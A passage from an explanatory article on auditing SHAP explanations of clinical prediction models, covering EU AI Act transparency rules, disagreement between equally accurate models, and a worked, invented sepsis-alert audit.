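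Article 13 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

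Medical devices may escape most of these requirements. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit Article 13 where product law already gives equivalent protection. A separate proposal would exempt medical devices from the high-risk requirements unless a further legal act applied them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The European Parliament is expected to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU. Technical standards could specify what Article 13 requires in practice, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026) lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

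Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they believe harms their health, safety or rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers only Annex III systems, so it includes emergency triage but not a device that is high-risk solely under Annex I. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether patients can use the right before then.

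Article 86 does not require a comparison between models either. A hospital could truthfully tell a patient that urea was the main factor in a triage decision, without adding that creatinine would have been the main factor in an equally accurate model.

### Stable models that disagree

Zhang and colleagues propose stricter checks than the rules require. They would repeat SHAP on 1,000 bootstrap samples or with several random seeds, and fail a model if its leading features change rank substantially or have inconsistent effects. They would also check whether the leading features make medical sense. Their example is a study that trained eight models to predict *E. coli* infection in intensive care, chose a support vector machine with an AUC of 0.745 and explained it with SHAP. Their procedure does not include explaining the other seven models.

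*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Kamal, Talbert and colleagues, 2026), presented at the artificial intelligence conference FLAIRS, shows why testing one model's stability is insufficient. The researchers applied their framework, MEDAL, to XGBoost and a random forest trained on a large trauma triage dataset. Both types of model were highly stable when the training data was perturbed, and their accuracy was comparable, but they relied on different logic. Each would probably pass a stability test like the one Zhang and colleagues propose, yet the explanation a hospital got would still depend on which model it had bought.

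Kamal and colleagues add that distinct models may give identical predictions for different reasons. Comparable accuracy does not establish that these two models did this, because some of the difference in their logic may come from patients for whom they predicted different risks.

MEDAL compares explanations by correlation, by permutation tests on the top features, and by cosine similarity, which for two lists of attributions a and b is

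Σ a_j b_j / √( Σ a_j² × Σ b_j² ).

Cosine similarity does not change when one model's attributions are multiplied by a positive constant, which is useful when models have different output scales. But it can understate disagreement. The two invented kidney models, with attributions of (1.6, 0.4, 0.5) and (0.4, 1.6, 0.5), have a cosine similarity of 1.53/2.97, or 0.52, even though they rank the features in opposite orders, giving a Spearman correlation of −1. An auditor should therefore report more than one measure.

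Kamal and colleagues recommend keeping the models that predict well enough, then choosing the one whose logic best matches clinical guidelines. This is sensible for a model that will guide treatment, and it might have ruled out a pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. But if a developer picks the most guideline-like of six tied models, its agreement with the guidelines results from that choice and is not independent support for the guidelines. An audit report should state how many models the developer compared and why it chose the one it did.

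### Establishing the tie

In this invented example, a hospital uses XGBoost to estimate each inpatient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within 12 hours. The software alerts staff when the risk exceeds 20% and lists the features that contributed most to the estimate. According to the vendor's brochure, lactate and urea are the leading signs of sepsis.

The auditor should first ask the vendor for every candidate model, including those it rejected, with their settings, random seeds and predictions for the test patients. If the vendor hands over only a selection, the models' explanations might agree because the vendor left out the models that disagreed. The set should include at least two model families, and XGBoost and LightGBM count as one family.

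Before looking at any explanation, the auditor sets a tolerance of 0.01 in AUC and a rule for applying it. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, 2026) uses bootstrap confidence intervals to give a pass, fail or inconclusive verdict on each of five aspects of a clinical model's safety. In its main test, two aspects failed and one was inconclusive despite an AUC of 0.961. The auditor can apply the same three verdicts to a performance tie. Two models tie if the whole confidence interval for their difference in AUC lies within the tolerance, and they do not tie if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

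The hospital has 20,000 test patients, of whom 2,000 developed sepsis.

| Model | AUC | Difference from XGBoost (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (in use) | 0.842 | | |
| LightGBM | 0.843 | 0.001 (−0.003 to 0.005) | Tie |
| Neural network | 0.840 | −0.002 (−0.008 to 0.004) | Tie |
| Logistic regression | 0.838 | −0.004 (−0.009 to 0.001) | Tie |
| Random forest | 0.835 | −0.007 (−0.012 to −0.002) | Inconclusive |
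| Naive Bayes | 0.801 | −0.041 (−0.049 to −0.033) | No tie |

The random forest is detectably worse than XGBoost, because the interval for the difference between them excludes zero, but the gap may be too small to matter. The auditor keeps the random forest on file but leaves it out of the main comparison.

Two models with the same AUC can make different predictions, so the auditor should also compare their alerts. XGBoost and the logistic regression agree on whether to raise an alert for 95% of patients, but largely because most patients are far below the threshold. Of the 2,900 patients that at least one model flags, both flag only 1,900.

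### Making the attributions comparable

The auditor recalibrates the tied models on patients outside the test set, then computes marginal SHAP values for the log odds of sepsis, using the same 1,000 background patients for every model. A linear recalibration on the log-odds scale makes the sizes of the values comparable between models without changing their signs or ranking within each model.

As a basic check, an auditor should confirm that each patient's SHAP values add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, trained an XGBoost model on 253 records about malnutrition in Madagascar. Its AUC was 0.992, but for some records SHAP gave every feature a value of zero. If a prediction differs from the average, its SHAP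 values cannot all be zero, so the auditor should look for a fault in the calculation or in the choice of output. The researchers instead attribute the zeros to overconfidence, meaning that the model's confidence is so high that no feature seems to matter.

Such blanks can also distort a stability test. Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to every value so they could compare blank lists. Two blank lists then look identical, so an explanation with no content can score as perfectly stable.

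For the sepsis model, the sums are correct. When the auditor reruns SHAP on the same model with new background samples, the top three features change for only 1% of patients, so noise in the explainer is too small to account for any large difference between models. Each other source of variation needs its own test with everything else held fixed, as in the X-ray experiments.

### Comparing the tied models overall

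The table gives each feature's average absolute SHAP value. The last row treats urea and creatinine as one group.

| | XGBoost | LightGBM | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Breathing rate | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Urea | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Creatinine | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Temperature | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
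| White cells | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Kidney function (urea and creatinine) | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Over the six single features, XGBoost's attributions have a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with LightGBM's, 0.43 with the neural network's and 0.14 with the logistic regression's. A vendor that compared only XGBoost and LightGBM could have reported excellent agreement.

Retraining XGBoost would not have exposed the problem either. The auditor retrains it 20 times with new seeds and resampled patients, and urea ranks above creatinine every time, though 20 runs without a reversal are compatible with a true reversal rate of up to about 14%. The ranking is stable across XGBoost models but differs in another model family, much as Kamal and colleagues found for trauma triage.

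Urea and creatinine have a correlation of 0.85 in these patients, so the auditor adds their signed attributions for each patient, then averages the absolute values of the sums. Combining the two into one kidney function feature raises the correlation between the feature importances of XGBoost and the logistic regression from 0.14 to 0.90. Merging any two features that the models rank in opposite orders could improve agreement, so the auditor should define the groups from physiology or correlations in the data before seeing the rankings.

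Lactate is the leading single feature in all four models, but when features are grouped, kidney function overtakes it in 3 of the 20 retrained XGBoost models. Lactate, kidney function and breathing rate are still the three leading groups in all 20.

### Comparing explanations for one patient

Agreement over all patients does not guarantee agreement at the bedside. One patient with a temperature of 35.4°C has these attributions:

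| | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Breathing rate | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Urea | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Creatinine | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Temperature | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| White cells | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Adding the patient's attributions to the average log odds, which are −2.6 in both models, gives −0.5 in XGBoost (a risk of 38%) and −0.8 in the logistic regression (31%). Both models raise an alert. The two kidney attributions add up to 0.8 in one model and 0.9 in the other, so kidney function contributes nearly the same amount in both. Temperature counts towards sepsis in XGBoost and against it in the logistic regression. The attribution for white cells also changes sign, but it is close to zero in both models and would hardly affect a decision.

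All four tied models flag 1,600 of the test patients. The models have the same three leading features for 22% of these patients and the same three leading groups for 74%.

### Using the data to settle a disagreement

Some disagreements between attributions remain unresolved only because the models' performance is averaged over all patients. In the test set, 900 patients had a temperature below 36°C, and 144 of them (16%) developed sepsis. XGBoost predicted an average risk of 15% for this group, and the logistic regression predicted 9%. The logistic regression has a single weight for temperature, so it cannot raise the predicted risk for both high and low temperatures. XGBoost's prediction was closer to the observed rate, and its positive attribution for a low temperature describes these patients better.

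The same approach fails for urea and creatinine. The auditor finds 300 patients with high urea and normal creatinine, as can happen with dehydration. XGBoost predicts an average risk of 17% for them and the logistic regression predicts 11%. Of the 300, 42 (14%) developed sepsis, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 18%, which includes both predictions. The auditor therefore cannot tell from the available data which model uses the two measurements better.

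### Testing at another hospital

Lactate's attribution has been consistent in every comparison between models, but all of the models were trained on the same records. Where doctors had not ordered a lactate test, the hospital's software filled in a normal value. A normal lactate in these records can therefore mean that nobody suspected sepsis.

The auditor obtains records for 5,000 patients from a second hospital, which measures lactate in every patient. Of the 3,000 with a normal lactate, 210 (7%) developed sepsis. The four models predicted average risks of 3% to 4% for this group, so they all underestimated the risk. Patients with high lactate still developed sepsis more often at this hospital, so lactate does help predict sepsis, but part of its importance at the first hospital came from the doctors' decisions about whom to test.

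The audit finding could read:

> XGBoost, LightGBM, a neural network and a logistic regression tie on AUC at this hospital, within a tolerance of 0.01 chosen before the comparison. The result for a random forest is inconclusive. Lactate, kidney function and breathing rate are the three leading groups of features in all four models and in 20 retrained versions of XGBoost, though the order of lactate and kidney function is uncertain. The comparison does not support the brochure's claim that urea is a leading sign of sepsis, because the neural network and the logistic regression rank urea fifth of six features and give more weight to creatinine. Alerts should name kidney function and display both the urea and creatinine results. The models disagree about patients with temperatures below 36°C, whose risk XGBoost predicts well and the logistic regression underestimates. All four models underestimate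 risk in patients with a normal lactate at a hospital that tests everyone, and the vendor should correct this before selling the model to such hospitals. The SHAP values describe how the model makes its predictions. They are not evidence that changing any of these measurements would prevent sepsis.

A single number, such as the reliability score R(x), could not have shown that the data settle the disagreement over temperature but not the one over urea. It would also have missed the error about lactate, because the models agreed on lactate.

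### Relying on validation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue for relying on thorough validation instead of giving clinicians an explanation of each prediction. They point out that a heat map on an X-ray shows which area influenced the prediction but not which feature of that area did, and viewers tend to assume it was the feature they would have looked for. They also note that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that the drugs work.

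The sepsis example partly supports them. A calibration check at the second hospital exposed the error about lactate without attributions. But validation would not have helped with the pneumonia model, because asthma would probably have looked protective at other hospitals too.

Attributions can also help an auditor find inputs that may reveal the outcome. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict from clinical notes whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. The data covered 1,956 operations. They had used timestamps to remove late notes, but SHAP showed that the model still relied on words such as "discharge" and "dc", which could reflect plans that staff had already made. When they masked these words in the training notes and retrained the model, calibration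 improved, but the model identified fewer of the patients who went home the next day, and its AUC did not consistently improve.

Using such words would have improved the original model's score on an ordinary test set. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some of the words may reflect legitimate planning, so people who knew the notes had to interpret the attributions. Ghassemi and colleagues accept this use of explanations by developers and auditors, but they object to using explanations to justify a decision about an individual patient.

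### Using a model that people can read

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that a post-hoc explanation can't match a complex model on every input, because if it did, it could replace the model. Rudin also argues that hospitals don't have to give up accuracy for a readable model, because if many different models predict about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

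In the sepsis example, the logistic regression ties with XGBoost, so the hospital could use it instead. Staff could read its weights directly, see that a low temperature reduces the predicted risk, and replace the single temperature weight with a curve. If the new model still tied, the hospital would struggle to justify keeping XGBoost. Zhang and colleagues accept post-hoc explanations, but they also want interpretable models as a benchmark when performance is comparable.

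Interpretable models can also tie with each other, as the two invented kidney models and Breiman's three regression equations did. Using an interpretable model removes the doubt about whether the explanation is faithful to the model, but the explanation might still be different for another equally good model. With interpretable models, a hospital can see these differences without an explainer, and its doctors can decide which model they would rather defend.

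### Keeping the explanation and disclosing its limits

Zhang and colleagues accept post-hoc explanations if developers test their stability, report the results and validate them clinically. Caraker and colleagues recommend testing for instability with five models, averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models, and reporting ties between features that the average cannot separate. They also supply wording that developers can use to disclose instability.

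An auditor should ask for the measured reversal rate for each important pair of features, not just the number of models averaged. According to the paper's summary, averaging over 25 models cuts the rate of reversals below 1%, but in its own breast cancer data, the closest pair of features still changed order 30% of the time with 25 models.

This position suits hospitals that already depend on a complex model, and it fits the sepsis finding. The disclosure has to tell a doctor specifically that the ranking of urea depends on the model but the importance of kidney function does not, so a general warning that explanations may vary is not enough. When importance is given as a number, a range across the tied models would show this dependence better than a single value.

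### How clinicians use explanations

Disclosure is useful only if clinicians take notice of it. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units in 2024 and showed them alerts about deteriorating patients, each with explanations from two methods. For one patient, one method's top factor matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the other method's factors did.

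The disagreement did not worry most participants, as long as the alert was accurate. Twelve of the fourteen said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient, and that they should consider the explanation alongside other information. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Three warned that ambiguous factors could confuse them. Participants also thought junior staff would benefit more from explanations, and Rahman and colleagues suggest that explanations matter most while users are still learning whether to trust a tool.

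This is weak evidence that disagreement is harmless. All the alerts in the scenarios were correct, but nobody on a ward knows in advance which alerts are correct. The interviews also recorded only what 14 people said they would do. And the conflicting explanations came from different explanation methods, so the participants did not consider whether another equally accurate model would have produced a different explanation.

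*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested clinicians' actual decisions. In the study, 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Deliberately biased predictions reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when heat maps accompanied the predictions, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations therefore gave clinicians little protection against a bad model, which supports Ghassemi and colleagues' view that validation has to come first.

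Twelve participants in the Australian interviews said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking. A vendor with several tied models could exploit this by choosing the one whose explanations sound most familiar. Users would then trust the model more even though it predicted no better, which is another reason for auditors to ask about the rejected candidates.

The interviews also offer some guidance on what to display. Ten participants wanted information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs, and some saw little value in a factor like length of stay. Seven wanted short, optional explanations, and six wanted to know how certain the system was or whether it might be biased. *A Human-Centered Approach to Identifying the Challenges of Automatic Generation* similarly proposes translating LIME's output into shorter explanations for paramedics. Shortening is risky because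 a list of one or two features depends heavily on the exact ranking. The sepsis alert could show "kidney function", which is about as brief as "urea" and better supported, and let a doctor open the alert to see both laboratory results.
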